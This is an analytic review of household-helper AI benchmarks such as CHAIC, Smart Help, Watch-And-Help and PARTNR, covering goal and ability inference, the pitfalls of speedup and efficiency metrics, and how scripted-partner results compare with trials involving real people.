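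A failed attempt is good evidence that an object is beyond the partner's limits, but a successful attempt doesn't prove that the object is within them.

The partner follows hand-written rules and receives ground-truth object masks. It explores until it finds something useful, picks up the nearest target and delivers its load when it can't carry more. During the first half of the episode, it looks for a container before it collects targets. In the last quarter, it immediately delivers whatever it is holding, because the walk may be long. If it still hasn't found where the objects go, it starts delivering earlier, when 37.5% of the time is left.

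Under the published rules, the partner doesn't consider its own limits when it chooses a target. It goes for the nearest one, even if it will probably fail, and its failures show the helper what the partner can't do. A real person's limits would be harder to see. Someone who has used a wheelchair for years, for example, knows which shelves are too high and won't try them.

### Working from video

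Du and colleagues' own helper adds a behaviour model to the CoELA framework. A video network sorts the partner's actions into six classes: walking, putting something into a container, and successful or failed attempts to pick something up or put it down. The helper assumes that the partner is handling the nearest object on its map. GPT-4 receives all this as text and chooses the next plan from a list. In an example from the conference slides *Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), the network detects with 95% confidence that a girl has failed to pick up an orange, and the language model then chooses to get it for her.

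The researchers compared this helper with several others. The vision-language helper uses GPT-4o and receives the last ten camera images instead of the behaviour model's output. The rule-based helper follows nearly the same rules as the partner, but treats every object as a possible target. The oracle also uses those rules, but receives the true goal, the true object masks and information about what is already done. The table shows transport rates.

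| Task | No helper | Random | Rule-based | Vision-language | Language model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53% | 52% | 64% | 63% | 65% | 77% |
| High targets | 30% | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% | 49% |
| High containers | 37% | 36% | 45% | 43% | 49% | 69% |
| High goal location | 28% | 33% | 35% | 26% | 36% | 61% |
| Low targets | 51% | 50% | 66% | 69% | 70% | 82% |
| Obstacles | 7% | 21% | 44% | 40% | 42% | 60% |
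| Shopping | 37% | 39% | 49% | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| Moving house | 17% | 48% | 65% | 70% | 69% | 76% |

Not counting the oracle, the language-model helper did best in six of the eight tasks, but its lead over the rule-based helper was usually small. The lead was larger than four percentage points only in shopping, and these rates have standard errors of two to five points. Guessing the type of object matters most in shopping because four of the six shops sell the wrong type.

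Shopping is also a weak test of inference. The sample prompt for this task states that the partner moves slowly, that his child may run away and that he wants more of whatever type of item he has picked up, so GPT-4 only has to find out which type that is.

Du and colleagues measured goal inference by the share of delivered objects that were targets. Indoors, the random helper scored 0.14 to 0.31, the three non-random helpers 0.15 to 0.47, and the oracle 0.82 to 0.91. With a partner who had no physical limits, the language-model helper scored 0.25 and the random one 0.24, so it had learned almost nothing about the goal from watching the partner.

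The video network recognised 86% of actions correctly in validation, but those clips came from an agent whose only job was to follow the partner, and the researchers discarded clips in which the partner was mostly hidden. A working helper often sees its partner from far away, or for only part of an action. Du and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was poor at deciding when to watch and when to work.

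There don't appear to be any published CHAIC results for models newer than GPT-4o, and these tests date from May and June 2024. Current models may well interpret the videos better.

### Following too closely and clearing too little

The vision-language helper did worst when the child had to put objects in a high place. Together they delivered 26% of the objects, compared with 28% for the child alone and 33% for the child with a random helper. Du and colleagues explain that GPT-4o often couldn't tell what the partner wanted, so the helper kept following the partner. While following, it delivered nothing and sometimes blocked the partner's path. The two-point difference between this helper and no helper could easily be chance, but any helper that learns by watching risks behaving this way.

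*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of pairs of language-model agents in simulated homes, reports that telling a robot to predict its partner's next action lowered task success in nearly all settings. Information about what the partner was visibly doing improved coordination. The paper recommends confirming predictions by observation before acting on them. In CHAIC, a helper can spend most of an episode confirming its predictions this way.

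In the obstacle task, the wheelchair user can deliver very little alone. A helper is most useful at first when it clears the way, but Du and colleagues found that helpers using GPT-4 and GPT-4o often carried objects themselves instead. The prompt may partly explain this. In the sample prompt for the shopping task, the model is told to help transport as many targets as possible and to choose the best next action. Moving a couch delivers nothing immediately, and its value depends on what the partner can do afterwards.

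The table estimates how much the helper and the person each delivered by multiplying the helper's share of all deliveries by the transport rate. These estimates are approximate because both figures are averages over episodes.

| Helper in the obstacle task | Delivered by the helper | Delivered by the wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7% |
| Random | 2% | 19% |
| Rule-based | 8% | 36% |
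| Vision-language | 7% | 33% |
| Language model | 19% | 23% |
| Oracle | 23% | 37% |

The language-model helper carried more than twice as much as the rule-based one, but its partner delivered so much less than the rule-based helper's partner that the pair did slightly worse overall. The vision-language helper's partner delivered almost as much as the rule-based helper's partner, so by this estimate the criticism applies much more to the language-model helper.

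The language-model and vision-language helpers were also slow to deal with the runaway child in the shopping task. The child was away from the partner 38% and 39% of the time with these helpers, respectively, compared with 30% with the rule-based helper and 17% with the oracle. Du and colleagues suggest adding fixed rules for emergencies.

### Smart Help

Smart Help, which Cao and colleagues published a few months before CHAIC, uses a different simulator, AI2-THOR. The helper receives a symbolic description of whatever is in view, including whether the main agent's last action succeeded, so it doesn't have to recognise a failed grab from video. The main agent makes breakfast, makes coffee or tidies up, and each episode lasts at most 30 steps.

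Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe what the main agent can do: how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. The agent has at most one limitation in each episode.

Cao and colleagues trained the helper in two stages. They first trained a network on about 60,000 recordings to predict the main agent's current goal and abilities from five moments of its behaviour. The network's accuracy was 83.6%. They then trained the policy described earlier, which builds on this network.

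The reward discourages unnecessary help. The helper gets 20 points for completing one of the main agent's goals but loses 30 if the main agent could have done it alone, a net loss of 10 points. In one example, the main agent is holding a potato and can't open the microwave. A helper trained with the penalty only opens the door, while one trained without it also switches the microwave off later.

The penalty worked only when the researchers added it late in training. A helper trained with it from the start completed 18.1% of tasks, probably because a helper that can't yet tell which help is needed loses fewer points by doing nothing. A helper that first learned without the penalty and then trained with it reached the 48.3% reported earlier. Continuing without the penalty gave 48.8%, so leaving more to the main agent lowered the success rate by only half a percentage point. Knowing the main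 agent's abilities also seemed to help. In a version trained without the penalty, removing this information lowered the success rate from 41.9% to 37.4%.

The penalty raised "helping necessity", the share of the helper's completed goals that the main agent couldn't have reached alone, from 45.5% to 49.8%. But the published formula counts every failed task as zero, so this score should never exceed the success rate, and here it does. Cao and colleagues must have calculated it differently, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

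Smart Help also leaves out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the main agent could finish alone, so the test can't show whether the helper would stay out of the way of someone who needs no help. The 30-point penalty is also based on an assumption about how people feel, not a measurement. Still, Smart Help takes into account whether help is needed, which CHAIC's transport rate ignores. In CHAIC, a helper gets as much credit for taking over what its partner can easily do as for reaching the top shelf.

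Du and colleagues tested the Smart Help method on CHAIC, giving it the partner's true actions. It predicted the partner's goals with 93% accuracy, but the pair still delivered less than the partner alone in five of the eight tasks. The policy had only 10,000 training steps per task, because collecting that many took a day, so the result is weak evidence against the method. It does show that predicting a partner's goals accurately isn't enough if the helper hasn't learned to act on those predictions.

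### Telling "can't" from "doesn't want to"

A person who leaves a heavy box for the robot may be unable to lift it or may simply prefer to do something else. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for distinguishing inability from preference by watching the same partner over several tasks with known goals. The method samples 500 possible sets of abilities, plans how the pair would work together under each one, and keeps the sets whose plans resemble what happened. In a simulated household with 20 abilities, it made almost no errors after five tasks, but the simulated person planned much as the method assumed.

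Real people's abilities were harder to infer. Fifteen participants played 225 games based on Overcooked, in which the researchers switched off some of ten abilities. Comparing each set of abilities with a single plan misidentified 46% to 75% of the abilities, depending on the type of limitation. Using up to 50 different plans reduced the error rate to between 27% and 39%.

That is a large improvement, but the method still learned very little that would help a robot assist two of the three types of player. These players apparently lacked three of the ten abilities, so assuming they could do everything would be wrong for 30% of abilities. The improved method was wrong for 29% with one type and 27% with the other.

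A helper can also learn about a person's limits from how other people behave. In a home, it might notice that a relative always gets things down from the top shelf. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this idea to robots that carry an object together. The helper watches a robot with hidden joint or movement limits work with a partner, then takes the partner's place on a new task with obstacles. In the hardest setting, where both robots have an arm on a mobile base, the error after eight demonstrations was 0.042 when the helper considered only the limited robot's behaviour and 0.009 when it considered both robots' behaviour.

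The pair completed 63% of the new tasks in that setting when the helper used the limits it had inferred, compared with 26% when it ignored the limits and 70% when it was given the exact limits. But Ye and colleagues generated the demonstrations with the same model of behaviour that the helper uses to interpret them. The helper is also given the goal and chooses from a list of 475 possible sets of limits.

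Neither group tested its method on CHAIC, where the goal is also hidden. A person who walks past a high shelf of oranges may not want any, or may want them but know that the shelf is too high. A helper has to consider goals and abilities together to tell which is true, and asking may sometimes be quicker.

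## Scoring a helper and detecting harmful help

A helper can speed up most chores but ruin some, and the usual scores don't always show this. Suppose the main agent's goal is to put two plates, two forks and a wine glass on the dinner table. Alone, it delivers one object every 30 steps and finishes at step 150. Together with a helper, it delivers one every 20 steps and finishes at step 100.

### Five scores for one episode

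- **Success rate** gives the helper no credit, because the whole goal is complete within 250 steps in both versions.
- **Speedup** is the number of steps alone divided by the number with help, minus one. Here it is 150/100 − 1 = 0.5.
- **Cumulative reward** combines success and speed. Puig and colleagues subtract 0.004 for every step and add 1 for success. Finishing at step 100 gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and finishing at step 150 gives 0.4. A failure lasts 250 steps and earns nothing, so it scores −1.
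- **Transport rate** is the share of target objects delivered before the time limit. With a limit of 250 steps it would be 100% in both versions. If time ran out at step 90, it would be 60% alone and 80% with help.
- **Efficiency improvement** is the gain from the second agent divided by the larger of the two results. For steps this is 50/150 = 33%. For the transport rates at step 90 it is 20/80 = 25%.

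A paper can therefore report the same help as an improvement of 50%, 33% or 25%. In Communicative Watch-And-Help, two CoELA agents needed 57 steps, while one planner needed 111. Zhang and colleagues call this a 49% efficiency improvement, since (111 − 57)/111 = 0.49. As a speedup, it is 95%, since 111/57 − 1 = 0.95.

For step counts, a speedup of s corresponds to an efficiency improvement of s/(1 + s) when the help saves time. When the help costs time, the two scores are equal, so a chore that takes 50 steps without help and 100 with it scores −0.5 on both. Efficiency improvement stays between −1 and 1, while speedup has no upper limit.

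Cumulative reward penalizes failure heavily. If a chore that would have been completed at step 100 fails instead, the reward drops by 1.6, the same as the penalty for 400 extra steps. A helper that ruins one such chore has to save 40 steps on each of ten others to make up for it. Speedup penalizes failure much less, as the results on test-2 will show.

### How averages mislead

If a helper cuts one chore from 100 steps to 50 and stretches another from 50 to 100, the speedups are 1.0 and −0.5. Their average is +0.25, although the two chores take 150 steps in total with or without the helper. Averaging efficiency improvement avoids this particular error, because the chores' values are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel out.

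It doesn't always help, though. The next table compares two made-up helpers on chores that take 100 steps without help. With Helper A, every chore takes 80 steps. With Helper B, half of the chores take 50 steps and the other half take 200.

| | Helper A | Helper B |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedup | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average efficiency improvement | 20% | 0% |
| Average steps | 80 | 125 |
| Chores that took longer than alone | 0% | 50% |

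Helper B makes the chores take 25% longer on average. Yet its average speedup is as good as helper A's, and judging by its efficiency improvement, helper B would seem to make no difference. The average number of steps is the simplest check on both scores.

*MindZero* contains a real example. Twelve people did four household chores, and one of the helpers inferred their goals with the untrained Qwen3-4B.

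| Chore | Steps alone | Steps with the helper | Published speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 3 | 70 | 56 | 23.7% |
| Task 5 | 47 | 58 | −18.5% |
| Task 8 | 47 | 43 | 9.2% |
| Task 13 | 114 | 119 | −3.9% |

The average speedup was 2.6%, but the helper slowed people down on two of the four chores. Across all four, the steps total 278 alone and 276 with help, a difference of less than 1%. *MindZero* reports a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the average is consistent with no benefit. Without the results for each chore, readers could easily conclude that the helper was slightly useful on all of them.

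### When a helper beats the oracle

Efficiency improvement has a different weakness when the person can do very little alone. In CHAIC's obstacle task, the wheelchair user delivers 7% of the objects without help. The table compares Du and colleagues' published efficiency improvements with two other scores for the same helpers, calculated from the average transport rates.

| Helper | Transport rate | Published efficiency improvement | Recalculated from average rates | Share of the oracle's gain |
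|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 26% |
| Rule-based | 44% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 70% |
| Vision-language | 40% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 62% |
| Language model | 42% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 66% |
| Oracle | 60% | 0.87 | 0.88 | 100% |

The language-model helper beats the oracle on the published score, although the pair delivers 42% of the objects with the language model and 60% with the oracle. The rule-based helper drops from second place to fourth. The oracle is first again in the recalculated scores, which suggests that Du and colleagues calculated a score for each episode and then averaged those scores.

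If the wheelchair user delivers nothing alone in an episode, the efficiency improvement is 1 whether the pair delivers one object or all ten. Such episodes can't separate a good helper from a poor one, so the ranking of helpers depends on the other episodes. The task has only 12 test episodes, so a gap of 0.02 between two averages could come from a single episode.

The last column avoids this problem. It shows each helper's gain over the person alone as a percentage of the oracle's gain. For the language model this is (42 − 7)/(60 − 7) = 66%. This score also makes it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty, unless the oracle's gain is close to zero.

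Calculating efficiency improvement for each episode before averaging can also reveal harm. When the child had to put objects in a high place, the vision-language helper lowered the average transport rate only from 28% to 26%, but its efficiency improvement was −0.20, compared with −0.07 if calculated from the average rates. The helper probably lowered the transport rate sharply in a few episodes, perhaps by blocking the child's path, and made up for most of the loss in others.

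### What the time limit hides

If a helper keeps undoing the main agent's work, the chore may never end. But the simulator stops counting at step 250, so the measured harm has a limit that depends on how long the main agent takes to do the chore alone. The following values assume that a failed episode counts as 250 steps.

| Steps alone | Speedup if the chore fails with help | Speedup if help halves the steps |
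|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.80 | 1.0 |
| 100 | −0.60 | 1.0 |
| 150 | −0.40 | 1.0 |
| 200 | −0.20 | 1.0 |

A helper that ruins a 200-step chore therefore loses fewer points than one that ruins a 50-step chore, although it may have wasted more work. A helper that finishes one 200-step chore in 50 steps gains 3.0 points, which offsets 15 failures on other 200-step chores.

The limit can also understate a helper's benefit. If the main agent would need 400 steps alone and finishes in 200 with help, the true speedup is 400/200 − 1 = 1.0, but the measured one is 250/200 − 1 = 0.25 because the solo episode is cut off at 250 steps. A longer limit would reduce both errors. Leaving failed episodes out of the average would be worse, because a helper could then improve its score by turning slow successes into failures.

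### Faster on average, with more failures

In the test-2 results reported earlier, the best helper gave an average speedup of 0.21, but the success rate fell from 95.4% to 88.6%. The standard errors of the two success rates are about one and two percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both results can hold because most chores went faster and a minority failed. One made-up set of episodes that matches the published figures looks like this:

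| Share of runs | Steps alone | Steps with help | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6% | 125 | 98 | 0.28 |
| 6.8% | 125 | 250, failed | −0.50 |
| 4.6% | 250, failed | 250, failed | 0 |

The average speedup is 0.886 × 0.28 − 0.068 × 0.50 = 0.21. The average number of steps falls 12%, from 131 to 115. But the cumulative reward, the benchmark's own combined score, is 0.43 alone and 0.42 with help, so by that measure the helper would add no value.

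The real episodes varied much more in length, so the true reward could be somewhat higher or lower. The two success rates also don't show exactly how many chores the helper ruined. In 500 runs, a drop of 6.8 percentage points means 34 fewer successes. The helper therefore ruined at least 34 runs, and as many as 57 if it rescued all 23 that failed without it.

Whether such a helper is worth having depends on how bad a failure would be for the user. Someone who can send the helper out of the room when it gets in the way might accept one ruined chore in 15 for the time saved on the rest. The lower success rate could matter more than the speedup for a person who can't easily intervene.

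### Competent help towards the wrong goal

To measure the harm a helper can do by guessing the wrong goal, Puig and colleagues gave the planner-based helper a random goal. This goal conflicted with the main agent's in 40% of episodes, and the helper often undid work the main agent had finished.

Conflicts occurred in 65% of episodes of putting away groceries and preparing a meal. These two chores share seven kinds of food and drink but have different destinations, so a helper that confuses them carries every item to the wrong place. The average for the other three activities was about 23%, assuming the test set contains equally many episodes of each activity.

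The usual scores don't show whether a helper is in conflict with the main agent or merely slow. Suppose the main agent in the running example has put both plates on the table, then starts competing for the wine glass with a helper that is trying to put it in the dishwasher. At step 250 the episode is a failure, with a reward of −1 and a speedup of −0.40. A helper that blocked the kitchen door the whole time could get the same scores.

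The simulator already stores the information needed to tell the two cases apart. Researchers could count how often a goal predicate becomes true and then false again. In the fight over the glass, this happens every time the helper takes the glass off the table, while the helper in the doorway causes no reversals. A few reversals aren't necessarily harmful, because an agent may briefly move a plate to make room. But a count that keeps rising would show that the two agents are working against each other, even if they later finish the chore.

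A random-goal helper can also look almost harmless on average. Its speedup in *MindZero*'s household test was −2.2%, but that average could result from large gains and losses that nearly cancel out or from little effect in every episode.

### The same success rate, but slower

A harmful helper can leave the success rate almost unchanged when a person repairs its mistakes. *PARTNR* (2024), the set of household tasks to which LLawCo's researchers later added messages, includes tests with 129 people. They worked alone, with another person who controlled the robot, or with a robot controlled by a language model. The speedups in the table are based on average step counts.

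| Who did the chores | Success rate | Steps | Speedup | Subtasks done by the robot | Extraneous effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – | – | 9% |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 0.29 | 59% | 15% |
| Person and prompted language model | 91% | 4,268 | −0.29 | 16% | 12% |
| Person and fine-tuned language model | 92% | 3,443 | −0.12 | 26% | 13% |

With a second person helping, the chores went 1.29 times as fast. The robot with a prompted language model slowed them down (a speedup of −0.29), while the success rate fell by only two percentage points. The fine-tuned model was smaller, responded faster and did less harm. Both were versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024, so these results don't show how well current models would do.

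With the fine-tuned model, the person did 74% of the subtasks instead of all of them. *PARTNR* calls the robot's share "task offloading". This score alone would make the robot look useful, but the chore took 13% longer.

Extraneous effort is the share of successful actions that bring the task no closer to completion, such as moving an object that nobody needs. Pairs of two people had the highest extraneous effort but were still the fastest, perhaps because some duplicated work did not slow them much when both were making progress. The score is therefore better for explaining why a pair was slow than for ranking helpers.

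### Runs to compare with

Judging a helper's speedup requires a good measurement of how long the main agent takes alone. The agent's planner samples where unseen objects might be, so it can take 90 steps on one run of a chore and 120 on the next. Running each task several times without the helper reduces this noise and shows how often a chore takes longer by chance. If researchers compared one solo run with another, about half of the chores would take longer on the second run, so a helper that slows 30% of chores may not be doing any harm.

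The definition of the solo run should also state whether the helper is in the home. In *MindZero*, the helper stays in the home and stands still. This is a fair way to measure what its actions contribute, but a helper standing in a narrow doorway could slow the solo run and so raise its own speedup. Removing the helper from the home avoids this.

A random-goal helper shows how much of the benefit comes from knowing the goal. It is a stricter baseline than a helper that acts at random, which moves few objects and so can't do much damage. But in CHAIC's moving-house task, a helper that picked random plans achieved more than half of the oracle's gain, so a high score there is weak evidence that a helper understood what its partner wanted.

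Comparing a helper with the oracle helper shows how much a better guess about the goal could still increase the speedup. A speedup of 0.2 is poor if the oracle reaches 1.29, as it did in Puig and colleagues' 2023 test, but excellent if the oracle reaches only 0.25 because the home is small and the agents get in each other's way.

### What to report for each episode

Researchers should report the distribution over episodes along with the averages. A scatter plot of steps without help against steps with help would show every chore that got worse. In a table, the median, the worst tenth of episodes and the share of episodes made worse would be enough for most purposes. Researchers should separately list chores that went from success to failure, because the time limit makes these look milder than they are.

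Counting the objects a helper moves needlessly would capture harm that doesn't slow the main agent during the episode. Such harm barely affects speedup, as NOPA's results with and without returning objects showed. A simple measure is the number of objects that end up neither where they started nor where the goal requires them. Transport rate excludes these objects, although CHAIC's helpers often delivered things that weren't targets.

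The five main scores also leave out the helper's effort. Puig and colleagues' formal definition of the 2023 task subtracts a penalty for each of the helper's actions, but speedup doesn't include this penalty. In the running example, the main agent's work falls from 150 steps to 100, but if the helper is also busy for 100 steps, the total rises to 200. With a speedup of 0.21, two agents that are always busy use 65% more steps between them than one agent alone. This may be acceptable for a robot with nothing else to do, but less so for one with a small battery or several people to help.

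Reporting the two agents' effort separately also shows which one finishes last. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, which uses *PARTNR*'s tasks, the robot usually finished its share before the simulated human did, so the human's work determined how long the episode lasted. Letting the agents exchange what they knew about objects cut the number of steps by up to 25% with little change in the success rate. Most of the benefit came from shortening the period when only the human was working.

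Conversely, good help could look harmful if the task takes longer but the person does less of the work. Suppose the person in the running example delivers two objects in 60 steps and then sits down, and a slow helper brings the other three by step 160. The speedup is 150/160 − 1 = −0.06, although the person has worked for 60 steps instead of 150. Someone with guests arriving might prefer to finish sooner alone, while someone who tires easily would probably prefer the helper.

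## Checking results with real people

Almost all the scores so far are for helping a scripted partner. Several research groups also ran smaller tests in which a person controlled the main agent. The table compares the main ones.

| Study | People | Trials | Tasks | Helpers | Order of the helpers, compared with the scripted partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help | 12 | 90 | 30 | Planner with an inferred goal, hybrid, planner with a random goal | Same |
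| NOPA | 10 | 40 | 10 | NOPA, planner with the most probable goal, planner with a random goal | Same |
| CoELA | 8 | 80 | 10 | CoELA, CoELA without messages, planner with fixed messages | CoELA ahead of the planner in both |
| GOMA | 12 | 60 | 20 | GOMA, CoELA, a helper that shares random facts, a silent helper | GOMA first in both; random facts better than silence only with the script |
| MindZero | 12 | Not reported | 4 | Untrained Qwen3-4B, MindZero, Gemini 3 Flash | Top two swapped |

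The trial counts include runs without a helper, except in Watch-And-Help, where the solo runs come from a separate experiment with six people.

### Do the helpers rank in the same order?

In Watch-And-Help, each participant did a short tutorial and then seven or eight trials, at least two with each helper. After every trial, the participant rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the goal, how helpful it was and whether they would trust it to do its job. For helpfulness, 1 meant "hurting" and 4 meant "neutral". Puig and colleagues found that the ratings agreed with the objective scores, so people noticed which helpers were slowing them down.

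These trials did not test whether a helper can infer a goal from a real person's behaviour, because the planner still produced the recordings for the Watch stage. In NOPA's trials, the helper did have to infer participants' goals from their own moves, and the participants didn't know which helper they had. Puig and colleagues ran each of the ten episodes once without help and once with each helper. A single solo run is a rough baseline, but all three helpers share it in each episode, so an unusual solo run distorts the size of the speedups more than their order.

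*MindZero* allows the most direct comparison, because it gives numbers for both kinds of partner.

| Source of the helper's goals | Speedup with the scripted partner | Speedup with people | Standard error with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 2.3% | 2.6% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B after MindZero training | 19.1% | 19.7% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% | 23.4% | 6.4 points |

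The averages are closer than their standard errors would predict, so some of the agreement is luck. The speedup with MindZero ranged from 7.6% on one task to 37.5% on another. Still, tests with the scripted partner correctly showed that the untrained model was nearly useless and that the other two were much better.

Tests with people can also show differences between helpers that perform similarly in simulation. In *PARTNR*, a small fine-tuned model did about as well with simulated partners as a model nine times its size. With real people, the small model slowed the chores down much less than the larger model did. It also generated answers 8.6 times as fast, which the researchers consider important when a person is involved.

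The newest check compares a language model playing the user with real people. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that see through a user's wearable camera and give spoken-style advice, while the user does all the physical work. Gemini 3.1 Pro normally plays the user and is instructed to follow the assistant's guidance instead of its own intentions. The best of four assistants succeeded on 36.1% of tasks with this simulated user and 42.6% with three real participants. The weakest succeeded on 19.4% and 21.3%. The middle two switched ranks between the simulated and real users, but they were less than three percentage points apart, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of 36 tasks, in which one task accounts for 2.8 points.

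In all these studies, large performance gaps between helpers persisted with real people, but small ones sometimes reversed. Researchers can therefore use tests with a scripted partner to rule out a poor helper, but not to choose reliably between two good ones.

### People and messages

Switching off CoELA's messages made no significant difference when its partner was another AI agent, but it slowed the pair down when Zhang and colleagues had a person play the partner. In one trial with messages, the participant reported their progress and suggested how to divide the search. CoELA agreed and described its next move, and the two searched the home without overlapping.

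Participants rated their trust in CoELA at 6.3 out of 7 when it could talk and 4.7 when it couldn't (p = .0003). The question also asked whether they would feel safe doing the task with the helper or would rather do it alone, so the rating combines trust with a preference for working together. Each of the eight people rated several trials, so the p-value overstates the certainty if the test treated the ratings as independent, although a gap of 1.6 points is large.

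In GOMA's trials, unlike the others, participants rated whether the helper "communicates more than necessary". They rated the helper that shared random facts as talking too much. With people, that helper also lost its small lead over the silent one, because participants stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant remarks. A scripted partner could reproduce this loss of attention if it became less likely to read each new message after a series of useless ones.

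Ying and colleagues also found that people judge a helper's understanding by what it says. GOMA and CoELA used the same method to infer the goal, but participants thought only GOMA understood what they wanted, because CoELA talked only about its own part of the chore. Participants' ratings of how well a helper knows their goal therefore can't replace measuring the accuracy of its guesses directly.

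### The fight over the wine glass

In Watch-And-Help, people's one clear advantage over the scripted partner was that they completed more tasks when the helper had a random goal. Puig and colleagues gave the helper the same random goals with both kinds of partner, so people didn't get easier conflicts.

In one of these episodes, the main agent's goal was to put a wine glass and other objects on the dinner table, while the helper was trying to put the glass in the dishwasher. The scripted main agent went back for the glass every time the helper took it, and the two kept moving it until time ran out.

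The human player recognised the conflict, left the glass alone, and put all the other objects on the table before going back for it. The goal was therefore complete as soon as the glass reached the table.

If the person finishes at step 150, the cumulative reward is 0.4 instead of −1, which raises the average over 30 episodes by about 0.05.

However, the person's strategy worked partly because the episode ended at that moment. In a real home, the helper would still treat the dishwasher as the right place for the glass and could take it away again before dinner. The higher success rate shows that people can adapt to a mistaken helper, but it probably overstates how well they would do so outside the benchmark.

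Adapting in this way could also make it harder for a better helper to learn from its mistake. A person who ignores the glass for most of the chore gives much weaker evidence of what they want than a main agent that keeps taking it out of the dishwasher. A helper that infers goals from behaviour might conclude that the person doesn't need the glass. None of the three helpers in these trials could update its goal, so the trials can't show how often this would happen.

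### How large a difference could the trials detect?

Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between people and the scripted partner for two of their three helpers, and concluded that working with people is generally comparable to working with the scripted partner. But a test with few episodes can easily miss a real difference. One way to assess this is to calculate how large the true difference would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level.

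The smallest average difference between a human partner and a scripted one that a study can reliably detect depends on how much the difference varies between episodes, which the standard deviation measures. The average difference must be about 0.53 standard deviations with 30 paired episodes, as in Watch-And-Help, and about 1.0 with ten, as in NOPA. If the standard deviation were 40 steps, Watch-And-Help could reliably detect an average difference of about 21 steps, and NOPA one of about 40. Both are large for a chore that takes 100 steps.

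We can also use the published test statistics to calculate which differences are compatible with the results. In the Watch-And-Help rows below, positive numbers mean a higher cumulative reward with people, assuming all three tests subtracted the scores in the same order. For NOPA, the direction of the difference isn't clear.

| Helper | Paired episodes | p | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
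|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with an inferred goal | 30 | .1 | 0.33 | −0.05 to 0.70 |
| Hybrid | 30 | .62 | 0.09 | −0.28 to 0.46 |
| Planner with a random goal | 30 | .03 | 0.43 | 0.06 to 0.80 |
| NOPA | 10 | .40 | 0.28 | −0.44 to 0.99 |

Only the random-goal helper's result was significant, but the result for the planner with an inferred goal was close to it. The random-goal helper may therefore not be the only exception, and people may have scored somewhat higher with the inferred-goal planner too. That wouldn't necessarily mean that the planner helped them more, because cumulative reward also depends on how fast the main agent works, and people were slightly faster than the script even when alone.

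To show that two partners are equivalent, researchers would have to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then show that the true difference is within that range. If the partners did not differ, it would take about 35 paired episodes to rule out a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, and about 215 to rule out a difference of 0.2. Watch-And-Help had close to 35, so a somewhat larger version of the same experiment could have supported a modest claim of equivalence.

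*MindZero* is even more limited, because its standard errors are based on four task averages. Gemini 3 Flash was 3.7 percentage points ahead of the trained model, with a 95% confidence interval from −11 to 19 points. The paper reports p = .24 for this comparison, but the four published pairs give that value only in a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about .49, and neither result is significant. A difference between these two helpers would have to be around 20 points to be detected reliably, which is as large as the whole benefit of having the trained helper.

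The same data are better evidence for the effect of the training. The trained model scored higher than the untrained one on all four tasks, by an average of 17 points (interval 3 to 31, p = .03). This is good evidence that the training helped on these tasks, but four tasks are too few to show how much it would help on others.

More trials per person make the estimates more precise but also give people practice. In the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues, each of 16 participants built the same house five times, and the researchers warn that they may have become faster with practice. GOMA's participants each did one trial per condition, in random order, which spreads the effect of practice evenly across conditions. But each of the 20 scenarios had only three trials for five conditions, so no scenario was used with every helper, and one helper may have had easier scenarios than another.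 The safest design would test every helper on every task, with different people and a balanced order, but it would need many more participants.

### People with someone else's goal

The design of these trials also makes people behave more like the planner, a problem that more participants would not solve. Like the people in the solo runs, the participants in Watch-And-Help were given an exact goal, so they did not decide how to set the table. They were also told to be fast, and they chose each action by clicking on an object and picking from a menu. Some of the agreement between people and the planner therefore comes from the design of the experiment.

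Other studies also gave people their goals. In MindZero's trials, the screen showed the task, the remaining steps and the progress towards the goal. The Minecraft players could display the house they had to build as translucent blocks. Under these conditions, people rarely have a reason to change their minds, accept a water glass instead of a wine glass or stop early because the table looks good enough. This makes it easier to infer their goals by assuming they act efficiently than it would be in their own kitchens.

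The ratings have the same limit. Participants could judge whether the helper knew the assigned goal and was useful for finishing quickly, but not whether it respected their preferences, because the chore didn't involve any. The participants also didn't represent everyone who might want a helper at home. MindZero's were all students at one university, and Ying and colleagues recruited theirs from three.

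Researchers could also use the simulator to test whether a helper can work out what real people want. Each participant would privately write down what they want before setting a table for friends, and could revise the list as they go. The helper would have to infer these wishes from the participant's behaviour, and the participant would decide when the table was ready. Comparing the final table with the original and revised lists would show whether the helper had noticed a change of mind. These trials would be harder to repeat exactly than trials with a scripted partner, so they would work best as a final check on helpers that had already done well in scripted trials.

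## Checking what object-placement goals leave out

Even if people choose their own goals, writing those goals as a list of object placements leaves a lot out. Suppose the goal is to have two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table, and each of the following episodes ends at step 100 with these objects in place. Every episode counts as a success with a cumulative reward of 0.6, but the person would be happier with some than with others.

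| What happened | What the goal leaves out | Could a predicate about the final scene record it? |
|---|---|---|
| The plates are pushed together at one edge of the table | Arrangement | Yes, with predicates for relative position |
| One plate is dirty | Quality | Yes, with a predicate such as CLEAN(plate) |
| A guest was still drinking from the wine glass | Particular objects | Yes, if the goal gives the number of the right glass |
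| The helper interrupted the person's cooking twice to get at a drawer | Manner and order | No |
| Three cupboards are open | Side effects | Yes, with CLOSED(cabinet) |
| The guest has cancelled, so one plate would do | A wish that changed | Yes, if the goal can change during the episode |
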